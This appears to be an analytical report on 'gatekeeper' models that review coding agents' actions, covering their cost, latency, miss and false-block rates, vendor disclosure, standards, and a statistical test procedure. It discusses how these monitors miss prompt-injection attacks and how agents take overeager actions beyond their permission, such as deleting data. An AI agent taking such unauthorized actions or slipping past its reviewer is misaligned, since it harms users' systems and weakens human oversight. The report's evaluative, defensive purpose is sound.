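GPT-5.6 Luna took 3.09 seconds per check. At that speed, the 720 reviews in OpenAI's snapshot would take 37 minutes in total, and reviewing all 10,000 actions would take more than eight and a half hours. The delay matters if someone is waiting. If a developer's time costs $100 an hour, waiting for one check costs about 8.6 cents, more than 60 times what Luna's tokens cost in the cached example. If the agent works overnight, the same delay costs almost nothing. The cost of waiting may be why LangChain chose its default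 gatekeepers for speed.

A language model that returns only a probability can answer much faster than one that writes text. In Beno's tests, OpenAI's Decisions API had a median time of 190 milliseconds and cost $1.40 per thousand requests, while Jev 1.14 took 120 milliseconds and cost $0.46. Those requests were short and contained a single tool call without the conversation, so a gatekeeper that reads a whole session may be slower and more expensive.

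Before testing, Beno set limits of three seconds per request and $0.50 per thousand requests. Eight of the 23 models available for the comparison met the price limit and returned 95% of their answers in time. Only two of the seven most accurate models, Jev 1.14 and Mercury Decide, met both limits. Most of the other five were too expensive. A developer with this budget could therefore use one of the best models tested, but one who simply chose the cheapest of the eight would get Perplexity Decider Flash, which missed 6.8% of the hazards, compared with 1.8% for Jev.

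A higher cost didn't reliably mean better judgment. Solar Decide cost more than nine times as much as Jev, had a median time of 6.7 seconds, and missed more than ten times as many hazards.

The stronger model in a family can be faster than the weaker one. Clef Flash took a median of 2.6 seconds and the stronger Clef took 1.4, although shared server load may have slowed Clef Flash. Perplexity's stronger model took 2.4 seconds in the week of its launch and half a second two weeks later. A developer who switched to a weaker gatekeeper because of one slow week would still have its extra misses after the delay had ended.

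### When a better model pays for itself

The price of a review is only part of its cost. A fuller estimate adds the harm from missed actions and the disruption from false blocks:

expected cost = price + (danger rate × miss rate × harm) + (harmless rate × false-block rate × delay cost).

The danger rate is the share of reviewed actions that are dangerous, and the harmless rate is the rest. Harm is the average damage done when a dangerous action runs, and delay cost is the average loss from wrongly blocking a harmless one.

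Take an invented example in which one reviewed action in 1,000 is dangerous. Model A misses 25% of dangerous actions. Model B misses 10% and costs $0.0035 more per review, with the same false-block rate. Over 1,000 reviews, B costs $3.50 more and lets through 0.15 fewer dangerous actions on average. It pays for itself once the average harm exceeds

$3.50/0.15 ≈ $23.

That is less than most companies would pay for an hour of a developer's time to repair the damage.

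The threshold depends heavily on the danger rate. If only one reviewed action in 100,000 is dangerous, the threshold rises from $23 to about $2,300. Filters that reduce the number of reviews also affect this rate. Suppose 10,000 actions include one dangerous action, and the sandbox removes 9,280 harmless ones before review. The danger rate rises from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 720, and the threshold falls from $233 to $17. A good sandbox therefore reduces the cost of running a strong gatekeeper and makes each review more worthwhile.

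False blocks can matter as much as misses. Anthropic says a false block makes the agent retry once, after which it usually finds another way. Suppose each false block costs 50 cents in tokens and time. If model B also lowered the false-block rate from 1% to 0.4%, it would save about $3 per 1,000 reviews, which is nearly all of its extra price. It would then pay for itself once the average harm exceeded about $3. Used alone, auto-1b has a false-block rate of 3.2%, which would cost about $16 per 1,000 harmless actions. That is more than the price of the tokens for 1,000 cached Sonnet 5 reviews.

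Estimates of the harm from delay should also include the chance that an annoyed user switches the gatekeeper off. In writing about its code-review agent, OpenAI said that people bypass slow or noisy systems, and it chose to accept somewhat lower recall for that agent in return for fewer false alarms. The same tradeoff is riskier for a gatekeeper, because later tests can still catch a bug that the code reviewer misses, whereas a harmful command that the gatekeeper misses can delete a database immediately.

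The average cost of past incidents is a poor guide when a few harms are very large. If 999 out of 1,000 missed actions cost $5 each and the last one costs $100,000, the average is about $105, well above the $23 at which the better model pays off. But a company that examined 52 past incidents, as many as in Anthropic's test set, would have a 95% chance of finding only $5 cases and concluding that the cheaper model was the better buy.

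Even when its average is correct, the formula treats 20,000 losses of $5 as equal to one loss of $100,000. A company can absorb the small losses over several years but may not survive losing $100,000 worth of data in one afternoon. The formula is therefore more useful for choosing between gatekeepers on routine work than for deciding whether a model may approve changes to a production system. For high-stakes changes to production infrastructure, Anthropic still recommends that people review the agent's actions.

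### Who pays for the reviews

The formula adds up costs that different parties may bear. On August 7, 2026, Anthropic stopped charging subscribers on its Pro, Max, Ultra and Team plans for the gatekeeper's tokens. It planned to do the same for Enterprise and cloud customers the following month, but by late November it had only partly done so. According to Anthropic's documentation, review requests that Claude Code itself sends still counted toward token usage on Enterprise plans, the Claude API and the cloud platforms. Where the server does the reviewing, there are no separate requests to count. Companies on usage-based Enterprise plans pay for the counted requests, because their seat fee includes no usage and Anthropic bills every token at API rates.

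OpenAI made a similar choice. Reviews are free for people who sign in to Codex with a ChatGPT account and don't count toward their plan's limits, according to OpenAI's *Using Codex with your ChatGPT plan*. The rate card for Enterprise customers who pay by the token includes the same exemption.

When users pay for each review, they can save money by allowing more commands without review, choosing a cheaper gatekeeper or turning review off. Free reviews remove this reason to weaken the protection, but users who mistakenly believe they are paying can still weaken it. In the forum thread *What triggers codex-auto-review, why is its usage so high*, a customer noticed that the gatekeeper accounted for far more turns than the models the team had selected, and asked whether this was paid usage and how to disable it. One reply suggested returning to manual approval or loosening the policies if the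 gatekeeper used too many tokens.

When the vendor pays for every review but users suffer most of the harm from a miss, the vendor would choose a cheaper gatekeeper than users would want if it considered only its own bill. Concern for its reputation gives it a reason to spend more, since a widely reported disaster could cost it far more than the reviews do. That incentive is weaker for ordinary misses, which rarely become public.

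OpenAI's switch from GPT-5.4 Thinking to GPT-5.6 Luna as the Codex gatekeeper is consistent with pressure to reduce cost and latency, but doesn't prove it, since the newer model may judge permissions just as well. When OpenAI withdrew the older models from Codex for ChatGPT users at the end of August, it told GPT-5.4 users to switch to GPT-5.6 Terra, whose input price is ten times Luna's. It recommended Luna as the replacement for the smaller GPT-5.4 mini. OpenAI thus chose a lower tier for its own gatekeeper than it recommended to users of the same model.

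In tools such as Deep Agents Code, users generally pay their model provider for the reviews and also bear the harm from any harmful action the gatekeeper misses, so they have a reason to weigh both when choosing a gatekeeper. But they can see the price of the reviews on their bill, while a missed action may go unnoticed for weeks. Users who compare only what they can see will tend to choose too weak a model, even with their own data at risk.

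## What vendors disclose about the choice

Users who want to compare gatekeepers on more than price depend on what vendors publish. They would benefit from knowing which model does the reviewing, why the vendor chose it, which alternatives the vendor tested, what data it used for the tests, and what the error rates and sample sizes were. They would also benefit from knowing what happens when the model gives no verdict and how users learn that the model has changed.

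The table covers three agent tools and two open guard models, which anyone can download. "None given" means the vendor documents named here and in the earlier sections contain no answer.

| | Claude Code | Codex | Deep Agents Code | GPT-OSS Safeguard | Qwen3Guard |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Model and version** | Sonnet 5 for Claude Code's own requests; none given for server review | GPT-5.4 Thinking at low effort in April; only a label in the documentation | Three named defaults, otherwise the main agent's model | 20B and 120B versions | 0.6B, 4B and 8B versions |
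| **Reason for choosing it** | None given | More powerful models did better | Lower latency | Suits nuanced written policies | Benchmark scores |
| **Alternatives tested** | Other prompts and inputs | Other models, unnamed | None given | GPT-5 Thinking and the base models | Rival guard models and its own other sizes |
| **Test data** | Real and synthetic actions, attacks | Real requests, synthetic attacks and overeager actions | None given | Internal test with several policies | Public benchmarks of prompts and responses |
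| **Error rates** | Yes, with sample sizes | Yes, without sample sizes | None given | Accuracy | F1 scores |
| **If there is no verdict** | Blocks | Blocks | Denies, then asks the user | Depends on the surrounding software | Depends on the surrounding software |
| **How users learn of a change** | Documentation gives the current default | Label stays the same | Screen shows the reviewing model | Downloaded copy doesn't change | Downloaded copy doesn't change |

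The three tool vendors are clearest about failures, perhaps because users notice a blocked action at once and want an explanation. They disclose least about the alternatives they tested, though that information matters most for setting a minimum capability.

Users cannot match the current gatekeeper to a published error rate for any of the three tools. LangChain names the model and shows it on screen but gives no test results. OpenAI gives results but no longer names the model. Anthropic names its model and publishes results, but the best-known error rate is for a different model.

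Even LangChain is slightly unclear about which model does the reviewing. In September 2026, one of its pages listed separate default gatekeepers but also described the reviewer as "the active model". The phrase may mean whichever gatekeeper is active, or it may be left over from when the main agent's model did the reviewing.

Anthropic and OpenAI disclose much more about their policies than about their models. A Claude Code user can print all the default rules with the command `claude auto-mode defaults`, and OpenAI publishes the Codex reviewer's policy with the program's source code. Anthropic says that when Claude Code blocks an action, in most sessions it gives the name of the matching rule, such as "Data Exfiltration", as the reason. Users can therefore check which rule the gatekeeper applied, but not how reliably the current model applies it.

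### The label in Codex

Until April 16, 2026, Codex's public source code included the name of its gatekeeper model, `gpt-5.4`. On that day, according to *Purpose-Built Agent Models* (2026), OpenAI replaced the name with `codex-auto-review`, a label that its servers match to a model. Two weeks later, Trębacz and colleagues identified the model as GPT-5.4 Thinking, so the label probably referred to the same model at first. But OpenAI can now change the gatekeeper without changing the public code.

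This helps security because, if a gatekeeper turns out to have a serious weakness, OpenAI can replace it for everyone at once, without waiting for users to update Codex. It can also try a new model on a small share of users first. The drawback is that two people with the same version of Codex may have different gatekeepers on the same day, and neither can tell.

Some users have tried to identify the gatekeeper from their usage statistics. In July 2026, a subscriber started the forum thread *Codex Analytics shows GPT-5.4 for most turns*. The subscriber had set Codex to GPT-5.5 and had never selected GPT-5.4, yet GPT-5.4 accounted for the great majority of 8,558 turns in a month. Another forum member replied that these turns were automatic reviews.

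In August, the customer who started *What triggers codex-auto-review, why is its usage so high* had a chart that showed `codex-auto-review` where a model name would normally be. The customer asked which underlying model did the reviews and whether it was always the same one. The only answer was that the model's name was `codex-auto-review`, as shown in the screenshot.

If the July reply is right, the older chart was more informative, because it would have shown a switch from GPT-5.4 to a smaller model. The August chart would look the same before and after such a switch.

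Later clues point to two different models. *Codex Auto-Review Model Not Found?*, a troubleshooting guide from the software company Aident AI, mentions a reported fault in which some model menus listed the hidden reviewer as a second entry for GPT-5.6 Terra. However, Yang and colleagues identified the reviewer as GPT-5.6 Luna in November. OpenAI may have used both at different times, or the menu entry may have been wrong. The evidence for Luna is stronger because the report of the menu entry is second-hand.

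In May, OpenAI's documentation page on automatic review referred readers to the April post for test results. That post gave error rates for GPT-5.4 Thinking, but the documentation page named no model, so users couldn't tell from it whether GPT-5.4 Thinking was still reviewing their commands.

The label also causes trouble for companies that connect Codex to another provider, because Codex requests a model called `codex-auto-review` and many providers don't have one. According to Aident AI's guide, the review then fails and Codex blocks every action that needs review, while the main agent keeps working normally. The guide recommends returning approvals to the user. It warns against having the company's gateway redirect the label to an ordinary chat model, which would stop the errors but leave the reviews to a model that nobody had tested for that job.

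### How an error rate goes stale

Anthropic's gatekeeper missed 17% of overeager actions in a March 2026 test, when it ran on Sonnet 4.6. By September, the default was Sonnet 5. Both facts are public, but the March result is not evidence of Sonnet 5's miss rate.

The current miss rate could be lower or higher. Since March, Anthropic has added blocking rules and given the gatekeeper more facts, which may well have reduced the misses. But a change that helps overall can introduce new mistakes, as happened when Anthropic strengthened the gatekeeper against Apollo's attacks.

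In August, Anthropic published new results but didn't name the gatekeeper's model or repeat the test on the 52 overeager actions. The new figures can't replace the earlier 17%, because they come from paid testers' clearly dangerous commands and Apollo's deliberately malicious attacks, whereas the 52 actions came from agents that were trying to help. Anyone who cites the 17% should therefore give its date and model.

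Repeating the test would take little computing, but it could detect only a large improvement. Suppose that Sonnet 4.6 missed nine of the 52 actions and that Anthropic gave the same 52 to Sonnet 5. Only the actions on which the two models disagree show which is better. If Sonnet 5 caught six of the nine and missed nothing new, all six disagreements would favor it. For two equally good models, the probability of such a one-sided result in either direction is

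2 × (1/2)⁶ ≈ 3%.

This would be fairly good evidence that Sonnet 5 is better. But if it caught five of the nine and missed one new action, the disagreements would split five to one. Equally good models would produce a split at least that uneven about 22% of the time:

2 × (1 + 6)/2⁶ ≈ 22%.

In this second case, the miss rate would fall from 17% to 10%, which looks like a clear improvement but could easily be chance.

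An error rate can also become outdated when the main agent changes, even if the gatekeeper stays the same. The 52 actions came from the Claude models that Anthropic's employees were using by March. Opus 5.5 may go beyond its permission less often than those models did, but in less obvious ways. The gatekeeper would then check fewer dangerous actions but miss a larger share of them. To keep its figures current, a vendor needs to collect new mistakes from each generation of main agents, as well as test each new gatekeeper.

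### What guard-model documents disclose

Developers of open guard models say more exactly which model a user gets. OpenAI's *gpt-oss-safeguard-120b* model card gives the sizes of both versions of GPT-OSS Safeguard, which have 117 billion parameters (5.1 billion active at a time) and 21 billion (3.6 billion active). Qwen3Guard comes in three sizes built on Alibaba's Qwen3 models. *TRACE* (2026), a safety benchmark for reasoning models, lists 1.19 million in-house training samples for Qwen3Guard, but no number for Llama Guard 2, 3 or 4.

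A downloaded model also stays the same until its owner replaces it. A company that measures the model's error rate in June can be sure in December that it is still running the same model. This removes one reason the measured rate might be out of date, though the policy and the agent's actions can still change.

The *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* (2025) gives results for several sizes of one model on the same data, a comparison that the tool vendors leave out. On a multilingual test of model responses, the 4B version had a higher F1 score than the 0.6B version in every language group, by 0.8 to 4.7 points. A developer can use such figures to judge whether the larger model is worth its cost.

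The choice of mode can matter much more than model size. Like TS-Guard, Qwen3Guard has a strict and a loose mode for texts it labels "controversial". On a multilingual test of user prompts, switching the 4B version from strict to loose lowered its F1 score by at least 12 points in most languages, and in one from 84.8 to 40.5. The sizes were compared on a different test, so the gaps aren't directly comparable. A Qwen3Guard score means little without the mode, and F1 alone doesn't show how many errors are misses and how many are false blocks.

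TechInformed reports that both versions of OpenAI's GPT-OSS Safeguard were more accurate than GPT-5 Thinking, a much more general model, on an internal OpenAI test that required applying several policies. OpenAI also said that classifiers trained on large labeled datasets can still do better on some complex risks.

OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* recommends the model when high-quality, explainable labels matter more than latency. The model may suit an agent that works overnight better than one whose user is waiting.

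OpenAI's *Performance and baseline evaluations of gpt-oss-safeguard-120b and gpt-oss-safeguard-20b* (2025) lists hallucinated chains of thought among the safety challenges the company observed. The explanation that comes with a verdict may therefore be wrong about the policy or the case, so even a plausible one can't replace a measured error rate.

Most of this evidence concerns harmful text rather than unauthorized actions. *SalamahBench* (2026), a safety test for Arabic language models, describes how Qwen3Guard gives a user's prompt or a model's response a safety label and a category of harm, such as violent acts. A command to delete a colleague's files contains no harmful language, so a high score for detecting harmful text is weak evidence that a model would stop it. A developer could not have predicted from such scores how much the results of Qwen3Guard and GPT-OSS Safeguard would differ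 in Jing and colleagues' permission test.

A guard model's documentation also can't specify what happens when the model gives no usable verdict, because that depends on the program that calls it. Mozilla.ai describes its version of such a program on the page *gpt-oss-safeguard*. The program prompts the model to end its answer with "VIOLATION" or "SAFE". If the program finds neither word, it rejects the content and records a parsing failure. Another developer could use the same model and let the action run when the verdict is missing.

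Mozilla.ai's version returns the verdict and the model's reasoning but no probability. A tool therefore can't follow the approach ProCreations recommends for auto-1b, which is to use a score to pick out doubtful cases for a stronger model.

### Disclosure across deployed agents

The vendors of Claude Code and Codex appear to leave some of the seven questions unanswered, but they disclose more than most. Staufer, Feng and colleagues (2026) examined 30 widely used agents in *The 2025 AI Agent Index*, including chat assistants, browser agents and platforms for automating office work. They recorded 45 facts about each agent from public sources and gave the companies four weeks to correct the entries. The companies made substantive comments on only four of the 30 entries.

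Eight of the 45 facts concern safety, evaluation and social impact, which makes 240 entries for the 30 agents. The researchers found no public information for 135 of them, or 56%. The share varied by type of agent:

| Type of agent | Safety entries without information |
|---|---|
| Chat assistants with tools | 42 of 96 (44%) |
| Browser agents | 24 of 40 (60%) |
| Enterprise platforms | 69 of 104 (66%) |

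The developers of 25 of the 30 agents disclosed no internal safety results, and the researchers found no information about outside testing for 23. Only ChatGPT Agent, Codex, Claude Code and Gemini 2.5 Computer Use had system cards for the agent itself. A test of the underlying model doesn't cover the agent's tools, permissions and safeguards, including the gatekeeper.

Claude Code was the only agent with information for all eight safety entries. The agents from Moonshot AI and Manus had information for one each. Staufer and colleagues recorded whether information existed and what it covered, but did not test the agents. Even when all eight entries have information, the evidence can therefore have large gaps, such as the missing comparison between Claude Code's gatekeeper and other models.

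The index closed on December 31, 2025, before Anthropic and OpenAI released their automatic reviewers, so it shows how much companies disclose about agent safety in general, not about gatekeepers. It also leaves out frameworks for building agents and agents that can only write code. Developers of smaller coding tools may disclose more or less than the companies in the index.

One of the researchers' case studies covers HubSpot, which sells marketing and sales software and lets businesses build agents that can run in the background without approval. HubSpot discloses that these agents use PurpleLlama, Meta's collection of open safety tools, and that a firm called PacketLabs tried to break into the system. But it publishes neither the methods nor the results of that test, so customers can't judge how well the agents are protected.

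## What would make a minimum defensible

Even a customer who knew a gatekeeper's exact error rates would still have to decide how many misses are too many. Standards bodies and lawmakers could set that limit. So far they mostly ask companies to manage and test their AI systems, and let the companies decide how many errors are acceptable.

### What standards and laws require

The official guidance closest to the gatekeeper's job is *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training* (2026), from the US standards institute NIST and the US security agencies NSA and CISA. "Super intelligence" is the US government's new term for AI. The guidance is mainly for companies that train or evaluate highly capable agents with little supervision, but the agencies say it may also apply to companies that deploy them. They advise companies to give an agent only the access its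 task needs, restrict its network connections to an approved list where possible, and state the task's limits in its instructions. They also advise having both people and AI systems test control measures before a company deploys them.

A gatekeeper is one such measure. But all ten practices are voluntary, and those on technical controls name no minimum model or error rate.

The agencies' definition of a control incident covers significant actions that nobody instructed the agent to take and that compromise an explicit or implicit policy. This fits overeager actions well, but the agencies count actions that result from a prompt injection as instructed, so a company that built its test set only from control incidents would leave out injections.

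In *Federal agencies recommend cyber controls, independent testing for frontier AI systems*, Johnson (2026) interprets the guidance as a warning against relying solely on AI systems to restrain other AI systems, but the sentence he quotes concerns only who should test the controls. He also reports that Chris Painter, president of the evaluation organization METR, told Congress in October that leading AI companies rely almost entirely on AI systems to monitor models under test, because there is too much data for people to read.

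More specific US guidance may follow, but slowly. NIST's *SP 800-53 Control Overlays for Super Intelligence Systems* project is adapting the institute's catalog of security controls to AI. As of October 20, its overlays for single agents and groups of agents were still proposals. In its January outline, *Control Overlays for Securing AI Systems* (2026), NIST placed agents last among five planned publications and aimed to finish the series in 2027. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Hamin, 2026), a NIST draft open for comment until December 18, classifies attacks and defenses, and NIST (2026) intends it to inform later standards. In February, NIST also launched an initiative on agent standards (SiliconANGLE, *NIST launches AI Agent Standards Initiative as autonomous AI moves into production*, 2026). The law firm Pillsbury thinks the initiative could eventually influence what customers require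 of vendors.

The other likely sources of a minimum are the software security nonprofit OWASP, the international standards bodies ISO and IEC, the European standards body ETSI, the private agent standard AIUC-1, and the EU's AI Act.

| Document | Status | What bears on gatekeepers |
|---|---|---|
| OWASP's Top 10 lists for language-model applications and agents | Voluntary | Give agents few permissions; enforce authorization in the target system instead of leaving it to a model |
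| OWASP's AI Security Verification Standard | Voluntary | A checklist of security requirements that testers can verify |
| ISO/IEC 42001 | Voluntary, with certification | Assess AI risks and monitor performance |
| ETSI EN 304 223 | Voluntary | Test AI systems for security before release |
| AIUC-1 | Voluntary, with certification | Have outsiders test AI agents |
| AI Act, Article 15 | Binding for high-risk systems | Achieve appropriate accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity |

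None of these sets a minimum model or a maximum miss rate for gatekeepers. Article 15 comes closest, because it requires the instructions for a high-risk system to state its accuracy and how the provider measured it. But the Act sets no numerical threshold for "appropriate" accuracy, and its high-risk category covers particular uses, such as screening job applicants, which usually excludes ordinary coding agents. Even the provider of a high-risk system could probably declare the accuracy of the whole system without reporting the gatekeeper's miss rate.

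### A test procedure

General guides to AI testing offer more practical help. NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* introduces a voluntary draft on benchmarks, released in January. ANSI's *NIST Seeks Comments on New AI Evaluation Framework* (2026) reports that NIST released a draft framework in August for organizations that want to build their own tests. The procedure below also draws on *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, a group of nine countries and the EU. The example is Larch, an invented coding agent.

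1. Define the harms. Larch's developers separate severe actions, such as deleting production data or leaking a password, from recoverable ones, such as restarting a test server that the user wanted left alone.
2. Set the limits before anyone sees results. To get the maximum miss rate, the developers divide the misses they can tolerate per year by the dangerous actions they expect to reach the gatekeeper. They expect 100 severe actions and can tolerate one miss, which gives 1%. They expect 400 recoverable ones and can tolerate 20 misses, which gives 5%. They also set a maximum false-block rate of 1%.
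3. Fix the inputs and the policy. Every candidate model gets the same recorded transcripts, rules and time limit, at a stated reasoning effort. The developers may adapt the output format to each model, but only on separate practice cases.
4. Collect and label the cases, then hold them back. Nobody may use them to adjust the prompt. If a model does the labeling, people check a representative sample.
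5. Test the candidates on the same cases and score them all by the same rules.
6. Choose the cheapest model that meets every limit.
7. Retest after any change of model, prompt or tool.

Separate limits for severe and recoverable actions have a precedent in aviation. Princeton University's *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026) points out that aircraft systems must meet reliability targets that depend on the consequences of a failure. An ordinary accuracy score, by contrast, gives a badly formatted answer the same weight as a deleted database.

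The exception for output formats in step 3 follows the International Network's advice. Every model should be scored the same way, but a prompt poorly suited to a model reveals little about what it can do. Yang and colleagues ran into this problem when Opus 5.5 refused review requests written for another model.

A single run per dangerous case isn't enough, because a blocked agent may try again. Suppose the gatekeeper allows a particular deletion in one run out of five. If the agent proposes it three times, the chance that it gets through at least once is

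1 − 0.8³ ≈ 49%.

Larch's developers run each dangerous case five times and count it as missed if any run allows it. The Princeton researchers also run each task five times and recommend reporting worst-case results as well as averages.

Wrong labels can decide whether a model meets the minimum. If three actions labeled dangerous were in fact authorized, a perfect gatekeeper would appear to miss three. Rechecking only the cases that a developer's preferred model got wrong can only improve that model's score. It is fairer to recheck every case on which the models disagree and a random sample of the rest, without knowing which model gave which verdict.

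### How many cases the test needs

If a gatekeeper misses a share m of dangerous actions, the chance that it catches all of n independent test cases is (1 − m)ⁿ. A test with no misses supports a miss rate below m at 95% confidence if that chance is at most 5%:

(1 − m)ⁿ ≤ 0.05, so n ≥ ln 0.05 / ln(1 − m).

To show with 95% confidence that its miss rate is below 5%, a gatekeeper must pass a test of at least 59 cases without a miss. For a miss rate below 1%, the test needs at least 299 cases. At this confidence level, a gatekeeper with a true miss rate of exactly 5% would still pass the 59-case test about one time in 20.

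A test can also allow some misses if it has more cases:

| Misses allowed | Cases to support a rate below 10% | Below 5% | Below 1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 29 | 59 | 299 |
| 1 | 46 | 93 | 473 |
| 2 | 61 | 124 | 628 |
| 5 | 103 | 208 | 1,049 |

The smallest test rejects many good models. A gatekeeper that truly misses 2% of dangerous actions has only a 30% chance of catching all 59 cases. The test with 208 cases and up to five misses supports the same claim, and the same gatekeeper has a 76% chance of passing it. The developers have to choose a row before they start. If they added cases after each miss until the result looked acceptable, the 95% confidence level would no longer hold.

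Collecting this many real dangerous actions is hard. Even a perfect score on the 52 overeager actions in Anthropic's March test would have supported only a claim that the miss rate was below 5.6%. A vendor also needs this many cases for each kind of harm it makes a claim about. If 20 of 299 severe cases are password leaks, a perfect score supports a miss rate below 1% overall but only below 14% for leaks.

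The same table also applies to false blocks. Larch's limit of 1% requires a test of 1,049 harmless actions with at most five blocked. This test is easier to arrange because ordinary use supplies plenty of harmless actions.

### Related and synthetic cases

A developer can turn one dangerous scenario into ten by changing the file names, but a gatekeeper that misses one version will probably miss the others. If cases come in groups of k, and r measures how strongly results within a group agree (from 0 for independent to 1 for identical), the effective number of cases is roughly

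n / (1 + (k − 1)r).

With 300 cases from 30 scenarios, ten versions of each, and r = 0.5, the effective number of independent cases is 300/5.5 ≈ 55. A perfect score would then support a miss rate below about 5.3%, not below 1%. Repeated runs of one case don't add independent cases either, though they measure consistency.

NIST's *New Report* draws a related distinction between a model's accuracy on a fixed benchmark and its accuracy on the wider population of similar questions. Estimates of the second need a wider margin of error because a different selection of questions might have given another result. Two models can therefore differ significantly on the benchmark but not on the wider population. A company choosing a gatekeeper needs the second estimate because its users won't repeat the test cases.

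Synthetic cases may also be easier than real ones, and a margin of error doesn't account for that. A model asked to write dangerous actions may produce obvious ones, whereas Anthropic's gatekeeper failed mostly on ambiguous consent in real sessions. If the synthetic cases are easier, the true miss rate can exceed the limit no matter how many cases the developers generate, so they should report results for real and synthetic cases separately.

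A company that records near-misses can add new real cases without waiting for damage. NIST, NSA and CISA define near-misses as events that did not become control incidents but presented a foreseeable or imminent risk of doing so.

### Comparing candidates with a stronger model

Testing several models makes it more likely that a bad one passes by luck. If five models each miss 5% of dangerous actions, the chance that at least one passes the 59-case test can be as high as 24%.

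Larch's developers avoid this by fixing in advance the order in which they test models. They start with the model they expect to judge best, which also serves as the reference, then move to the next cheaper one after each pass and stop at the first failure. They can accept a bad model only if they wrongly pass the first bad one they reach, and the chance of that is at most 5% however long the list is. The drawback is that they may never test a cheap model that would have beaten a more expensive one.

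Here are the invented results for three models, in the order of testing:

| Model | Severe missed, of 473 | Recoverable missed, of 208 | Harmless blocked, of 1,049 | Cost per 1,000 reviews | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| L | 0 | 3 | 5 | $14 | Pass |
| M | 1 | 5 | 3 | $5 | Pass |
| S | 9 | 14 | 4 | $1 | Fail |

The limits allow one severe miss, five recoverable misses and five false blocks, so M is the cheapest model that passes. Without limits on misses, S might have seemed the better choice because it blocks hardly any harmless work and costs a fifth as much as M.

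Because L and M judged the same 681 dangerous cases, the developers can compare them case by case. M missed six and L missed three:

| | L caught | L missed |
|---|---|---|
| **M caught** | 674 | 1 |
| **M missed** | 4 | 2 |

The four cases out of 681 that only M missed show what the company gives up by not paying for L. At 95% confidence, the true share of such cases is below about 1.3%, so M's miss rate is at most about 1.3 percentage points above L's on similar cases. M would qualify if the developers had agreed in advance to accept a difference of up to two points. Finding "no significant difference" would not be enough, because a test with too few cases can fail to distinguish a good model from a poor one.

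The two cases that both models missed may lack a fact or a rule that a stronger model wouldn't supply.

Comparing a gatekeeper with another model can't replace the absolute limits. A rule that required a gatekeeper only to match GPT-5.6 Sol would have accepted GPT-5.6 Luna in Yang and colleagues' Codex test, even though both models missed nearly all the unauthorized actions.

### When to test again

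A new gatekeeper model or reasoning effort needs the full test. A new tool or automatic-approval rule changes which actions reach the gatekeeper, so the old test cases may no longer represent the actions it reviews. The same is true when the main agent changes and makes different mistakes.

A held-out test becomes less reliable as developers learn from it. Suppose Larch's developers study M's five recoverable misses and rewrite the policy to prevent them. A second run on the same 208 cases might show no misses, but this wouldn't support a claim of a lower miss rate, because the developers wrote the new policy for those five cases. The old cases remain useful for catching mistakes that the rewrite introduces. To make a new claim about the miss rate, the developers need cases they haven't studied, so it helps to set aside several test sets at the start.

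If another company hosts the gatekeeper model, the developers should request a fixed version. If the provider doesn't offer one, the developers can run a small set of known cases every day and start a full retest when verdicts change more than usual.

### A disclosure for an invented agent

*Guidance and Templates for Public-Facing AI Documentation* (Amironesei and Dunietz, 2026), a NIST draft, proposes a common form for documents about AI systems. NIST says the draft includes lists of fields that a document should or could contain, and it plans to submit the draft to standards bodies as a proposal. The page below fills in fields for a gatekeeper.

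| Field | Larch 3.2, December 1, 2026 |
|---|---|
| Gatekeeper | Model M, version of October 12, medium reasoning effort |
| If it gives no verdict | Larch blocks the action after 20 seconds and asks the user after two failures in a row. No other model takes over. |
| Actions it reviews | Commands that leave the sandbox, network access, changes to remote systems |
| Actions it doesn't review | Edits inside the project folder, commands that an administrator has allowed |
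| What it receives | The user's messages, the agent's tool calls, shortened tool outputs |
| Limits, set on November 3 | Severe misses below 1%, recoverable misses below 5%, false blocks below 1%, each at 95% confidence |
| Severe actions missed | 1 of 473 (0.2%) |
| Recoverable actions missed | 5 of 208 (2.4%) |
| Harmless actions blocked | 3 of 1,049 (0.3%), including two because of unreadable answers |
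| Scoring | A dangerous action counts as missed if any of five runs allows it. |
| Source of the dangerous cases | 44 from real sessions and 637 staged in test projects, each from a different scenario |
| Result on real cases alone | 0 of 44 missed, which supports a miss rate below 6.6% |
| Alternatives tested | L cost $14 per 1,000 reviews, compared with $5 for M, and passed with no severe and 3 recoverable misses. S cost $1 and failed, with 9 severe and 14 recoverable misses. |
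| Known weakness | In four of the six misses, the gatekeeper treated approval of an earlier action as approval of a new one. |
| Not tested | Attackers who adapt to model M; conversations in languages other than English |
| Changes | Larch repeats the test before it changes the model, policy, inputs or tools. The status line shows the gatekeeper's version. |

Larch's claim of a severe miss rate below 1% depends mostly on staged cases. Customers can see this from the page and decide how much to trust the figure. Those with stricter needs can also see that L missed no severe actions and ask to pay for L.

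The entry about alternatives does not need to name a competitor's models or reveal how the vendor negotiated its prices. The error counts alone would provide most of its value.

### Whether disclosure helps attackers

Naming the model that reviews actions helps attackers, who can buy access to it and rehearse an attack thousands of times without alerting Larch's developers. Publishing error counts gives away much less, because an attacker can't tell from "5 of 208" which five cases the model got wrong. The developers can publish the counts and keep the test cases and missed commands private, at least until they have fixed the problem.

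The model's identity may not stay secret. Yang and colleagues identified the Codex gatekeeper despite OpenAI's label. Secrecy also does nothing to prevent overeager actions, which involve no attacker.

A vendor that wants to hide the gatekeeper model's name could give each new version its own label, such as "reviewer 7", and publish that version's test results. An outside auditor could check which model the label refers to. Customers would then know when the gatekeeper had changed and whether the published error rates still applied, which they can't learn from OpenAI's permanent label.

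### Whether vendors would game the test

A vendor under pressure to pass a known test may tune its gatekeeper to that test. The International Network recommends keeping questions or answers private to reduce this risk. According to PYMNTS's *NIST Launches AI Model Evaluation Program to Benchmark Performance*, NIST has started a program that tests models on data hidden from their developers, though it will begin with models that interpret images.

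Hidden cases don't help if the vendor can try as often as it likes. Suppose a vendor submits ten versions of a gatekeeper, each with a 5% chance of passing by luck. If their results are independent, the chance that at least one passes is

1 − 0.95¹⁰ ≈ 40%.

The organization that holds the cases should therefore limit the number of attempts and publish how many the vendor made. It also must be independent of the vendor. NIST, NSA and CISA recommend working with outside auditors, but Johnson reports criticism that Anthropic and OpenAI rely too heavily on a small group of little-known organizations for this work.

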